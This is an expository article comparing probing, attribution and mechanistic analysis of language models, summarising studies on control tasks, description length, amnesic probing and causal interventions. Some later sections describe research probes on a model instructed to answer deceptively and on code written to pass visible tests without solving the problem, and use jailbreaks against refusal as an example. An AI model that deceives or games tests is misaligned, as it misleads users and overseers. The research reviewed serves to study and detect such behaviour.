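# Mechanistic explanations of language models compared with probing and attribution: what each kind of evidence shows

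## What do probing, attribution and mechanistic analysis each try to find out?

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that govern its computation, to improve these predictions over a very large body of text. Nobody writes down the resulting procedure, so an engineer can print every weight and every intermediate value and still not know how the network puts a plural verb after a plural subject. Interpretability is the research field that tries to explain how networks do such things.

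In probing, a researcher trains a separate classifier, the probe, to predict some property of the text from the network's internal activations. In attribution, she scores each input token or internal part by how much it contributed to an output. In mechanistic analysis, she tries to work out the computation that leads from input to output. The results answer different questions, and much confusion comes from presenting an answer to one question as an answer to another.

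### How the two kinds of network process text

A recurrent network processes a text one token at a time and keeps a single vector of activations, its hidden state. At each step it combines the old hidden state with a vector for the new token. In the simplest version the update is

$$h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b)$$

where $x_t$ is the vector for the current token, $h_{t-1}$ the previous hidden state, $W$ and $U$ are weight matrices, $b$ is a vector of constants, and tanh squashes each entry to a value between −1 and 1. The weights are the same at every step. A further matrix turns the hidden state into logits, one raw score per token of the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. A popular variant, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), adds gates that control how much of the old state survives, but the principle is the same: anything that an early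 word contributes to a late prediction has to pass through every hidden state in between. Mathematically this is a dynamical system, a rule that moves a point through a space, with each new word giving the point a push.

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, keeps a vector for every token and updates each of them layer by layer. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each vector as a running sum, the residual stream, to which two sorts of component add their outputs. (The hidden state of a transformer is the value of this sum at one layer and one token.)

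Attention heads move information between positions. For the token at position $i$, a head compares a query vector computed from that position with a key vector computed from each position up to and including $i$, and a softmax turns the comparisons into weights $a_{ij}$ that add up to 1. The head then adds

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

to the residual stream at position $i$. The weights $a_{ij}$ determine where the information comes from, and the matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what the head takes from there and in what form it arrives. Feedforward blocks work on each position separately. They multiply the vector by one matrix, apply a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiply by a second matrix. Each entry in the middle, a neuron, acts roughly as a detector for some pattern, and adds its own fixed output vector in proportion to how strongly the pattern is present.

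After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix converts the final vector into logits. Every component contributes to that vector by addition, and the conversion is linear, so the logit of a word is (leaving a normalisation step aside) a sum with one term per attention head, one per feedforward block and one for the original token vector. This sum alone does not explain the logit, because a head with a large term may only be passing along what earlier layers prepared, and the sum does not show this.

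### Three questions about one sentence

In the sentence "The boys near the car greet...", the verb is plural because its subject, "boys", is plural, although the nearest noun, "car", is singular. A model that has processed "The boys near the car" should therefore score "greet" above "greets". The logit difference, the score for "greet" minus the score for "greets", measures how strongly the model favors the correct verb. We will assume this difference is positive, so the model gets the verb right.

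A researcher using probing would ask whether the hidden state at "car" contains the number of the subject. She records the hidden state at the corresponding position in thousands of sentences, some with singular and some with plural subjects, then trains a probe on most of them and tests it on the rest. If the probe does well, and better than on control tasks with meaningless labels, the hidden state contains the subject's number. This result doesn't show whether the model's choice of verb depends on that information.

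With attribution the question becomes which words the logit difference depends on. One way to find out is to delete "boys" and compute the difference again. Another is to take the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the vector of a token changes slightly. Ferrando and colleagues present a contrastive form of this score, due to Kayo Yin and Graham Neubig, which suits the example well:

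$$\lVert \nabla_{x_i} \left( f_w(x) - f_o(x) \right) \rVert$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector of the $i$-th token, $f_w$ is the score of the word that the model predicts ("greet") and $f_o$ is the score of the alternative ("greets"). The score for "greet" alone would mix grammar with meaning, because it also depends on how likely boys near cars are to greet anyone. Subtracting the score for "greets" removes much of what the two verb forms share. A large value for "boys" means that, for this input, the choice between the two forms is sensitive to that word. But the length of a gradient is never negative, so a large value for "car" would not show whether "car" favours the singular or the plural.

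Researchers use mechanistic analysis to identify the intermediate steps of the computation. In a transformer, one hypothesis might be that an attention head at the position of "car" gives most of its weight to "boys" and copies a vector that marks the plural, which a later feedforward block converts into a higher logit for "greet". In a recurrent network, it might be that one direction in the hidden state takes on a "plural" value at "boys" and that the update rule preserves this value through the next three words, including the singular noun. Researchers can test such a hypothesis by activation patching. They copy the relevant activation from a run on "The boy near the car" into the run on the original sentence and check whether the logit difference falls or changes sign.

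Knowing the steps is useful partly because different procedures can agree on a given sentence. Imagine one network that makes the verb agree with the first noun and another that makes it agree with the grammatical subject. On "The boys near the car", both could produce the same verb, the same probe accuracy and much the same attribution scores. On "Near the car the boys greet...", the first network would get the verb wrong, because the first noun is "car" but the subject is "boys".

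### What "mechanistic" means

Other sciences used the word "mechanism" before machine learning adopted it. In *Thinking about Mechanisms*, an influential account based on neurobiology and molecular biology, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a final one. In chemical neurotransmission, for instance, the entities are neurons, transmitter molecules and receptors, and the activities are releasing, diffusing and binding. In a diagram such as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and the explanation has a gap if nobody can say what that activity is.

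In the example, let A be the word "boys", B a hidden state that carries the plural, and C the high score for "greet". A probe can locate B, and an attribution score can connect A with C, but neither shows how A produces B or how B produces C. Machamer and colleagues also hold that an object counts as a cause only through its activity. For example, penicillin's activity is what cures pneumonia. By that standard, "this attention head handles agreement" is at best half of a mechanistic explanation, because it names an entity but leaves out what the entity does.

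Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, ties the concept to experiment. He says a mechanism consists of parts whose behaviour follows generalisations that continue to hold under interventions. It must also be possible in principle to change the behaviour of one part independently of the others, a requirement he calls modularity. A neural network meets this requirement almost trivially at the finest grain, because an experimenter can overwrite the output of one attention head while all the others still apply their own weights to whatever reaches them. It is much less obvious that the coarser parts in a human explanation, such as "the part that stores the subject's number", can be changed one at a time.

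Philosophers have since loosened the concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) includes a "minimal" definition, under which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for it. This definition requires neither regularity nor modularity. An account of how a network produced one verb in one sentence could therefore count as mechanistic, though Machamer and colleagues would also require the mechanism to work in the same way always or for the most part.

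Another source is the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system. The computational level describes the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level describes the representations and steps it uses to solve it, and the implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps. For the example sentence, "make the verb agree with its subject" is a computational description, and "store the number at the subject, ignore the noun inside the prepositional phrase, retrieve the number at the verb" is an algorithmic one. Particular heads and weights belong to the implementation level. Researchers doing mechanistic work on networks mostly try to find the algorithm and how the parts carry it out. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) recounts that some researchers in language processing already used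 "mechanism" in roughly this sense before the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" existed.

Chris Olah introduced the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, in a series of articles on image-recognition networks. He wanted to distinguish the analysis of circuits (subsets of a model's components and connections that carry out a task) from saliency maps, the dominant attribution method in computer vision, which researchers increasingly doubted. In 2021 his group turned to transformers and compared the work to reverse engineering a compiled program into readable source code. The practice is older than the name. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in the first version of a survey of causal methods, suggest that the first mechanistic study was arguably the 1986 paper that popularised backpropagation, because Rumelhart and colleagues inspected each weight and activation of their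 small networks to see what rule it encoded.

Researchers now disagree about what "mechanistic" means. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses. The narrow technical sense covers research that discovers causal mechanisms inside the network, at the level of its intermediate representations. The broad technical sense covers any study of a model's internals. The other two senses are cultural. One covers work by a particular research community, many of whom came to the subject through concern about AI risk, and the other covers all interpretability research. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that one popular guide classified activation patching as mechanistic, but not the model-editing paper it credited with the technique. They also note that mechanistic researchers now use gradient-based attribution again, although the label was supposed to exclude it.

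The strictest definition that Saphra and Wiegreffe discuss requires a mechanistic explanation to trace a complete causal path from input to output. This would rule out much of the best-known early work, including the account of induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated pattern by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and attending to what followed it. That account covers only part of the path, since it does not explain how the model detects the repetition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also require a step-by-step causal account, and add that the explanation must concern the network itself, refer to real entities within it and be falsifiable. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in the published version of their survey, use a broader definition that includes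 any study that explains or modifies a network's behaviour through its internal components, although they too think that the causal notion of mechanism makes the goal more precise.

Comparing the three families requires the narrow technical sense of "mechanistic". In the broad sense, training a probe on hidden states would already count as mechanistic research, so the families would not be separate categories.

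### Five kinds of evidence

The methods yield evidence of five kinds:

- Decodability: a probe can predict a property from a hidden state, whether or not the model uses it.
- Sensitivity: the output changes when an input token or an internal part changes slightly, at the particular input under study.
- Necessity: removing a component damages the behaviour, on the tested inputs and under the stated replacement.
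- Sufficiency: a component preserves or restores the behaviour when the experimenter replaces the rest.
- Dynamical structure: the hidden state moves in a characteristic way as tokens arrive, for example towards certain stable states or along a line of them.

Probing tests whether information can be decoded from a network's activations, and gradient-based attribution measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input or activations. Testing whether an internal part is necessary or sufficient for a behavior requires intervening on that part. Understanding how a network's state evolves from step to step requires studying the update rule itself, so this kind of analysis has played its largest role in work on recurrent networks.

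### The causal ladder

The computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions helps sort these kinds of evidence by strength. The first rung, association, concerns whether A and B go together. The second, intervention, concerns whether changing A changes B. The third, counterfactual, concerns whether B would have been different in a particular case had A been different. Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on the next. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the ladder to interpretability, using refusal, a chatbot's declining of a harmful request, as their running example.

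Let $h$ be the internal representation at some layer, and let $y$ record whether the model refuses. The associational question is whether $p(y \mid h)$ differs from $p(y)$, that is, whether knowing $h$ helps predict refusal. It can help even if $h$ has no influence on refusal, because an earlier layer could encode some other concept that affects both. The interventional question concerns $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h}))$, the probability of refusal when the experimenter sets $h$ to a chosen value $\tilde{h}$ and lets the rest of the computation run. The counterfactual question is what value of $h$ would have made the model refuse a particular prompt $x_0$ on which a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around refusal) succeeded.

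| Rung | Question about refusal | What the evidence licenses | What it does not license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go together with refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | The model represents refusal here, or this layer computes it |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change refusal? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
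| Counterfactual | On this jailbroken prompt, which change would have caused refusal? | In this run of the model, the change would have caused refusal | The same holds for other inputs, unless a structural model supports it |

Joshi and colleagues put probing and attribution on the first rung of the ladder, and activation patching and ablation (replacing a component's activation with zero, an average or its value on another input) on the second. Their placement of attribution is debatable, because deleting a word from a prompt is an intervention on the input, and their own overview lists changes to the prompt under intervention, the second rung. Mueller and colleagues describe LIME, a well-known attribution method, as intervening on inputs but not on the model's internals. That distinction seems better, because attribution by deletion can show that an output depends on a word but not how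 the model gets from the word to the output.

It is harder to say whether patching reaches the third rung, which concerns counterfactuals. Pearl's method for computing a counterfactual has three steps: infer the background factors from the observed case, change the variable of interest, and recompute the outcome with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that standard patching performs only the second step. But a neural network's computation graph is fully known, as Mueller and colleagues stress, and once the prompt and any random sampling are fixed, there are no hidden factors left to infer. If the variable is a raw activation vector, rerunning the prompt with a different value therefore appears to answer the counterfactual. If the variable is a concept such as "harmfulness", someone must first show that a given change to the activations changes that concept and nothing else.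 Joshi and colleagues list as an open problem the question of when patching in transformers coincides with a true counterfactual.

They also use "necessary" more strictly than is common. In their sense, a component is necessary if the output for a specific input would have been different without it, which is a third-rung claim. An ablation experiment that reports an average drop over a set of prompts shows only that the behaviour suffers on those prompts under that replacement. Even with evidence from the right rung, several explanations may fit the same interventions equally well (the problem of identifiability).

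Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of how often published claims go beyond their evidence, using 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. They compared the rung of each method with the rung suggested by the wording of the claim. In 53.5% of the claims that could be scored, the wording could be read as a claim on a higher rung than the method supports. The figure falls to 47% without the cases that rest only on conventional phrasing, such as "the circuit" where "a circuit" would be safer. About one claim in eight was two rungs too high, typically because it described a probing result with the verb "encodes". These numbers are rough, because language models did the annotation with only moderate agreement on the rung of a claim, and people checked only 43 of the claims against the original papers. The coding also treats "encodes" as a counterfactual claim even where the researchers may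 have meant only "is decodable from", so the study measures how easily a reader could be misled rather than how often the findings are wrong.

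## What does an accurate probe show?

Claims that a layer "encodes" some property of the text often rest on one number, the accuracy of a probe. What that number is worth depends on how a researcher gets it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, starts from a trained model $f$ and a separate probing dataset of texts $x$ with labels $z$, such as sentences in which annotators have marked every word as a noun, a verb and so on. The procedure has four steps:

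1. Freeze the model, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Run it on the texts and record the hidden state $h = f_l(x)$ at a chosen layer $l$ and position.
3. Train a classifier $g$ on most of these states to predict the label. The simplest choice is a linear probe, $p(z \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$, in which training adjusts only the matrix $A$ and the vector $b$.
4. Measure how often $g$ is right on states from texts that played no part in its training.

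A probe's accuracy estimates how well its type of classifier, trained on the same amount of data, can predict the label from that layer on similar texts. Low accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the layer lacks the information, since another classifier might extract it.

A probe's high accuracy means little without a baseline. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe to label names, such as those of people and places, from the hidden states of BERT, a transformer that learned to fill in hidden words. The probe was right 93.5% of the time, but always giving the most common label would have scored 86.1%. An untrained network can be an even stronger baseline. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) took ELMo, a recurrent language model, and replaced every weight above its word vectors with random values.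 A probe for parts of speech still reached 95.7%, compared with 97.8% on the trained network.

A probe's accuracy can be misleading for two main reasons. A flexible probe can learn the labelling itself from its training data, and a probe can rely on another property that correlates with the target.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check on how much a probe can learn by itself. For each word in the vocabulary they drew one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and gave that tag to the word wherever it occurred. "The" might become a verb in every sentence. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The same probe architecture then trains on the real labels and on the random ones, and the difference is its selectivity:

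$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

On the first layer of ELMo, probes with almost identical accuracy turned out to differ greatly:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

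The large nonlinear probe could memorise nearly any labelling of the vocabulary, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo had organised its states by part of speech. On a harder task, finding the word on which another word depends grammatically, a probe of the same type did slightly better on random labels (93.0%) than on real ones (92.3%). Shrinking the probe's hidden layer helped limit memorisation, but dropout, the most popular method, which switches off random units during training, did not reliably help.

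Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may make it easier to identify the word, which helps with both sets of labels. If so, part of the second layer's higher selectivity comes from word identity being harder to read there, rather than from a clearer representation of grammar.

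A control task rules out only the shortcut it was designed for. Giving each word a random label suits probes for properties of words, but Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply the idea to whole sentences. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts it to a different shortcut. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning recovers the correct answer when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning do so more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, with an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random successful state above a random failed one, and guessing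 gives 0.5.

Some researchers dispute the assumption behind control tasks that a probe's success on random labels must come from the probe itself. A hidden state usually contains the identity of its word, and that identity determines the random tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts the language model itself for the label. The probe reached 74.48% accuracy on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. By the logic of control tasks, this would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although a different test in the same paper had suggested the opposite.

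### Description length

Voita and Titov measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, and she must send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe assigns probability $p$ to the correct label, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so better predictions require fewer bits. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to send it.

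In the online version, Alice sends the labels in blocks. The first $t_1$ labels go without any probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels. Alice and Bob then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use it to encode the next block, retrain on the larger set, and continue. The total length is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

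where $\theta_i$ are the probe's weights after block $i$. Take 100 words that are either singular or plural. The first ten labels cost ten bits. If a probe trained on those ten gives each of the other 90 correct labels a probability of 0.9, they cost about 14 bits together, and the total is 24. With labels that follow no pattern, it stays near 100. A probe that eventually reaches high accuracy, but only after seeing most of the data, pays for its slow start.

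The variational version puts a price on the probe's weights directly:

$$L = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\left[C(\theta)\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agreed on in advance, and $\beta$ is the distribution after training. The first term measures how far $\beta$ has moved from $\alpha$, and it is the number of bits needed to send the probe. $C(\theta)$ is the number of bits needed to send all the labels when the probe has weights $\theta$, and the second term is the average of $C(\theta)$ over weights drawn from $\beta$.

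Accuracy and the number of bits needed to send the tags differ most clearly on ELMo's context-free word vectors. A large probe scored higher on Hewitt and Liang's random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the random tags took 267 kilobits to send and the real ones 163. On the first contextual layer, the gap was wider, with 470 kilobits for random tags and 85 for real ones. Encoding every tag without a probe would take about 5,100. The variational method also prunes units that the probe doesn't need. Both probes started with 1,000 units in each hidden layer. The probe for real tags kept 55 and 35 of them, and the probe for random tags kept 272 and 260.

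Description length also separates trained from untrained networks better than accuracy does. The random ELMo came within about two points of the trained one in accuracy on parts of speech, but its description length with the online code was 294 kilobits, compared with 192 for the trained one. Description length is also more consistent across probe designs. In eight of ten designs tested on the word vectors, accuracy was lower on the real task than on the random one, while description length was shorter for the real task in all ten.

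Measures still disagree about which ELMo layer "represents" parts of speech best. Encoding the labels takes fewer bits with the first layer than with the second (85 kilobits against 103), and accuracy also favors the first layer, but selectivity favors the second. Because these measures capture different things, the ranking of layers depends on which one is used.

### The mutual-information objection

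Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, think the worry about powerful probes is misplaced. If probing is meant to find out how much information a representation $R$ contains about a property $T$, they argue, the natural quantity is mutual information:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R) \;\ge\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the representation, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference between them is the information the representation carries about the label. Nobody can compute $H(T \mid R)$ exactly, but the average loss of a probe $q$, written $H_q(T \mid R)$, can never be smaller. Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on that information, and the most accurate probe gives the tightest one. On this view, a researcher who deliberately limits her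 probe just gets a worse estimate.

The same framework leads to an awkward result. Suppose that no two sentences produce exactly the same hidden states, which is almost certain when the states are vectors of real numbers. Then the sentence $S$ can in principle be recovered from its states, and since processing can never add information about a label,

$$I(T;S) = I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S))$$

BERT's states contain exactly as much information about syntax as the words it is given. The same is true of a random network's states, as long as no two sentences produce the same states. A perfect probe would therefore measure how far sentences determine their syntax, which is a fact about language, and would reveal nothing about the network.

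Pimentel and colleagues propose comparing the representation with a reduced version of itself, $c(R)$, such as a fixed vector for the word without its context. The gain is $I(T;R) - I(T;c(R))$. They estimated it for a multilingual BERT in eleven languages. For parts of speech, BERT improved on context-free word vectors in only five languages, and by less than 9%. For grammatical relations, it improved on them in all eleven, by at most about 12%. The true gain cannot be negative, but some of the estimates for parts of speech were, because the probes failed to extract information that BERT's representations must in theory contain.

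That failure points to the objection's weakness. Mutual information measures what could be extracted with unlimited skill and data, whereas the next layer of a network is a particular function with fixed weights. What that layer can use depends heavily on whether a property lies along one direction or is scrambled across the whole vector. Pimentel and colleagues concede that probing should be about ease of extraction, and ask for a rigorous definition. Description length is a reasonable candidate because it measures how hard the property is to extract. But it measures this for a probe that a researcher trained, and the network itself may not extract the property at all.

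### Removing what the probe finds

A network can contain information that is useless for its task. In an experiment Belinkov describes, Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' states.

Amnesic probing, the method of Elazar and colleagues, tries to find out whether a model uses a property by deleting it. They train a linear probe for the property and treat its weights as directions in the hidden state. For a single direction $w$, they replace each state $h$ by

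$$h' = h - \frac{w^\top h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

which removes the component along $w$ and leaves everything perpendicular to it alone. That probe now has nothing to work with, but another linear probe may find the property along a different direction. So they train a new one on the altered states, remove its directions too, and repeat until a probe does no better than within one point of guessing the most common label. The procedure is called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. The altered states then go back into the model, and the drop in its own accuracy at predicting words measures how much the deletion matters.

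Removing many directions might harm word prediction regardless of what they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also remove an equal number of random directions as a control. The original deletion might also remove other properties, so in a second control they give the model the correct label as an extra input and retrain its output step. If word prediction recovers, the missing label was enough to explain the harm.

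With the removal applied to BERT's last hidden states, on text in which BERT could see the word it had to predict, its accuracy before any removal was about 94%. The results were:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, amnesic removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
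| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

The coarse part-of-speech result is the most convincing. Removing random directions lowered accuracy by a few points, removing the probe's directions lowered it by 32, and returning the label restored it. By contrast, a probe could find the start of a phrase 85% of the time, yet deleting that information did not lower accuracy. BERT may have used it in earlier layers, as Elazar and colleagues suggest, but the final prediction did not depend on it. When BERT had to predict hidden words, its training task, the same deletion lowered accuracy by about 0.8 points, so the conclusion that the information is unused applies only to one layer and one kind of input.

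The grammatical-relation row is less reliable because removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's hidden state destroys nearly all the information there, as the random removal confirms. Returning the label brought accuracy back only to 73.8%, so other information had been lost too. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage from removal. Six is a small sample, but the phrase-boundary result alone is enough to show that a model does not necessarily use a property that a probe can read.

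### When removal damages something else

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, question whether INLP removes the right feature. They prove that a probe can put weight on an unrelated but correlated feature even when the target feature alone would give perfect accuracy. The proof applies to classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the closest examples.

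For example, suppose each state has two coordinates, one for gender and one for profession. The women in the data are at (1, 1), (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the men are at (−1, −1), (−3, −1) and (−3, 1). The sign of the first coordinate gives gender without error, with a margin of 1. But gender and profession coincide among the people closest to the boundary, so a probe that adds the two coordinates has a larger margin, √2, and training will favor it.

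INLP then removes the wrong direction. Projecting out (1, 1) moves the woman at (3, 1) to (1, −1), which changes the sign of her profession coordinate. A classifier that predicted profession from that coordinate and never used gender now misclassifies her. In amnesic probing, this error would count as evidence that the classifier relied on gender.

Kumar and colleagues checked this on trained networks, using classifiers built not to rely on the concept being removed. In one experiment, the classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and INLP removed the presence of negation words such as "nobody". Ideal removal would not have reduced the classifier's accuracy, but whenever contradiction and negation were correlated in the removal data, repeated projection reduced it to chance. On two Twitter datasets, accuracy fell below 60%. Stopping early doesn't solve the problem, because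 the first projections mix the features together. Continuing until the probe fails doesn't solve it either, because a probe can keep predicting the concept from task features as long as any remain.

Removing random directions would not expose this error, because they have no special relation to the task. The test in which Elazar and colleagues give the label back to the model is more likely to expose it, because a gender label can replace lost information about profession only to the extent that the two correlate. Their coarse part-of-speech result passed that test. Still, Kumar and colleagues give a good reason to distrust a drop in accuracy when the deleted property correlates with what the model has to predict, as most properties in language do.

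Perhaps the trouble is with deletion in particular. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared methods that remove a property with methods that change its value, for instance from singular to plural. They trained separate validation probes, on data in which the target and a second property were independent, and used them to grade each intervention. Completeness is $c = 1 - \delta(\hat P, P^*)$, where $\hat P$ is what the validation probe predicts for the target afterwards, $P^*$ is what it should predict, and $\delta$ is the distance between two probability distributions. Selectivity, in a different sense from Hewitt and Liang's, is

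$$s = 1 - \frac{\delta(\hat P_{\text{other}}, P_{\text{other}})}{m}$$

and measures how little the prediction for the other property changes, with $m$ as the largest change possible. Reliability is their harmonic mean, $2cs/(c+s)$. Suppose an intervention is meant to turn a singular subject plural, and the validation probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.9. Completeness is 0.9. If the probability that another noun is plural slips from 0.95 to 0.75 in the process, selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.95, or 0.79, and reliability is 0.84.

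Canby and colleagues found that no causal probing method was reliable at every layer of BERT, and that changing a value was far more reliable than removing it. The more reliable methods also had larger effects on BERT's behaviour. So some of the criticism of causal probing applies only to methods that remove values. However, the researchers tested only one model on one grammatical task, and they used probes to evaluate the methods.

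The same scores now serve as a benchmark for new methods. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports perfect completeness for its own method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M, and higher reliability than three older methods on most tasks. Perfect completeness means that a validation probe decodes the intended value from the altered state in every case, but it doesn't show whether the model's later layers decode that state in the same way.

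### A truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct

Even when a probe's direction affects behaviour, its weights may be a poor guide to what produces the effect. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google. They instructed the model to respond deceptively to factual statements, and it answered each with "True" or "False". The probe is a single direction $w$ in the layer 20 hidden state at the last token of the prompt, and it separates true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

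Tiwari and colleagues split this direction into parts using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates a hidden state as a sum of features, $h \approx \sum_i f_i d_i$. Each $d_i$ is a fixed direction from a dictionary of 16,384, and $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is active. Most features are inactive on any given text. The probe's score is then $w^\top h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w^\top d_i)$.

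They then ranked the features by alignment with the probe, $|w^\top d_i|$, and separately by the model's sensitivity to each feature. They measured sensitivity as the average of $|\partial M / \partial f_i|$ over the statements, where $M$ is the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False". Of the top 100 features in each ranking, 12 appeared in both, and the share was similar for the top 16, 50 and 200. Fewer than one of the top 100 would be shared by chance, so the rankings are related, but only weakly (a rank correlation of 0.10).

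Tiwari and colleagues then intervened by subtracting chosen features from the hidden state and counting how often the answer flipped. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model continued to answer with a valid "True" or "False" throughout. But removing the probe-only features changed the probe's own score about five times as much as removing the shared ones.

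The contrast between 27% and 6% flatters the shared features somewhat. In a stricter check, with the rankings computed on half of the statements and the removal tested on the other half, the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and the probe-only features 8.5%. The order survived, and also held across five random seeds, but the gap was modest. A comparison of sets of exactly 16 features is more informative:

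| 16 features removed | Answers flipped | Shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score, counting activity | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The most effective set of features came from the probe and the features' activity, without gradients. Removing the entire probe direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the model uses something this probe detected. *Decodability is Not Causality* is thus a broader title than the result supports. The method that failed was estimating each feature's influence from the probe's weights while ignoring how active the feature is.

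In the experiment, removing 16 shared features changed 86 of the 800 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True", and factual accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features push the model towards answering "True" whether or not the statement is true, so the experiment did not find features that control honesty. The effect also varied by subject, with 24% of answers changing for Spanish–English translations and none changing in two of the twelve categories.

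These results all come from one model, one layer, one autoencoder and one task with two possible answers. The choice of probe also matters. Tiwari and colleagues left a logistic-regression probe out of their main analysis because its most heavily weighted features depended on an arbitrary training setting. Its training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%, but the overlap between its top 30 features and those of a version trained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) fell as low as 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Probes with similar accuracy can therefore suggest quite different locations for the same property.

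The method did not transfer to the other probe they tried, a Qwen3-8B probe that detects code written to pass visible tests without solving the problem. The autoencoder's reconstruction preserved only 26% of that probe's score, and removing the selected features barely changed the probe's predictions on the original hidden states.

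## What does an attribution score show?

An attribution score measures how much an input token contributes to an output. Unlike training a probe, computing the score doesn't require a researcher to decide in advance which property to look for. But "contribution" has several reasonable definitions, so one method can give a word a positive score and another a negative score, even when both calculations are correct.

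### Gradients

Let $f(x)$ be the output under study and $x_i$ the vector of the $i$-th token. The simplest score is the length of the gradient, $\lVert \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \rVert$, which has no sign. A method called gradient × input takes a dot product instead:

$$\nabla_{x_i} f(x) \cdot x_i$$

If $f$ were linear, this score would equal the drop in the output when a vector of zeros replaces $x_i$. For a real network, it is an estimate that assumes the slope at the actual input stays the same all the way to zero.

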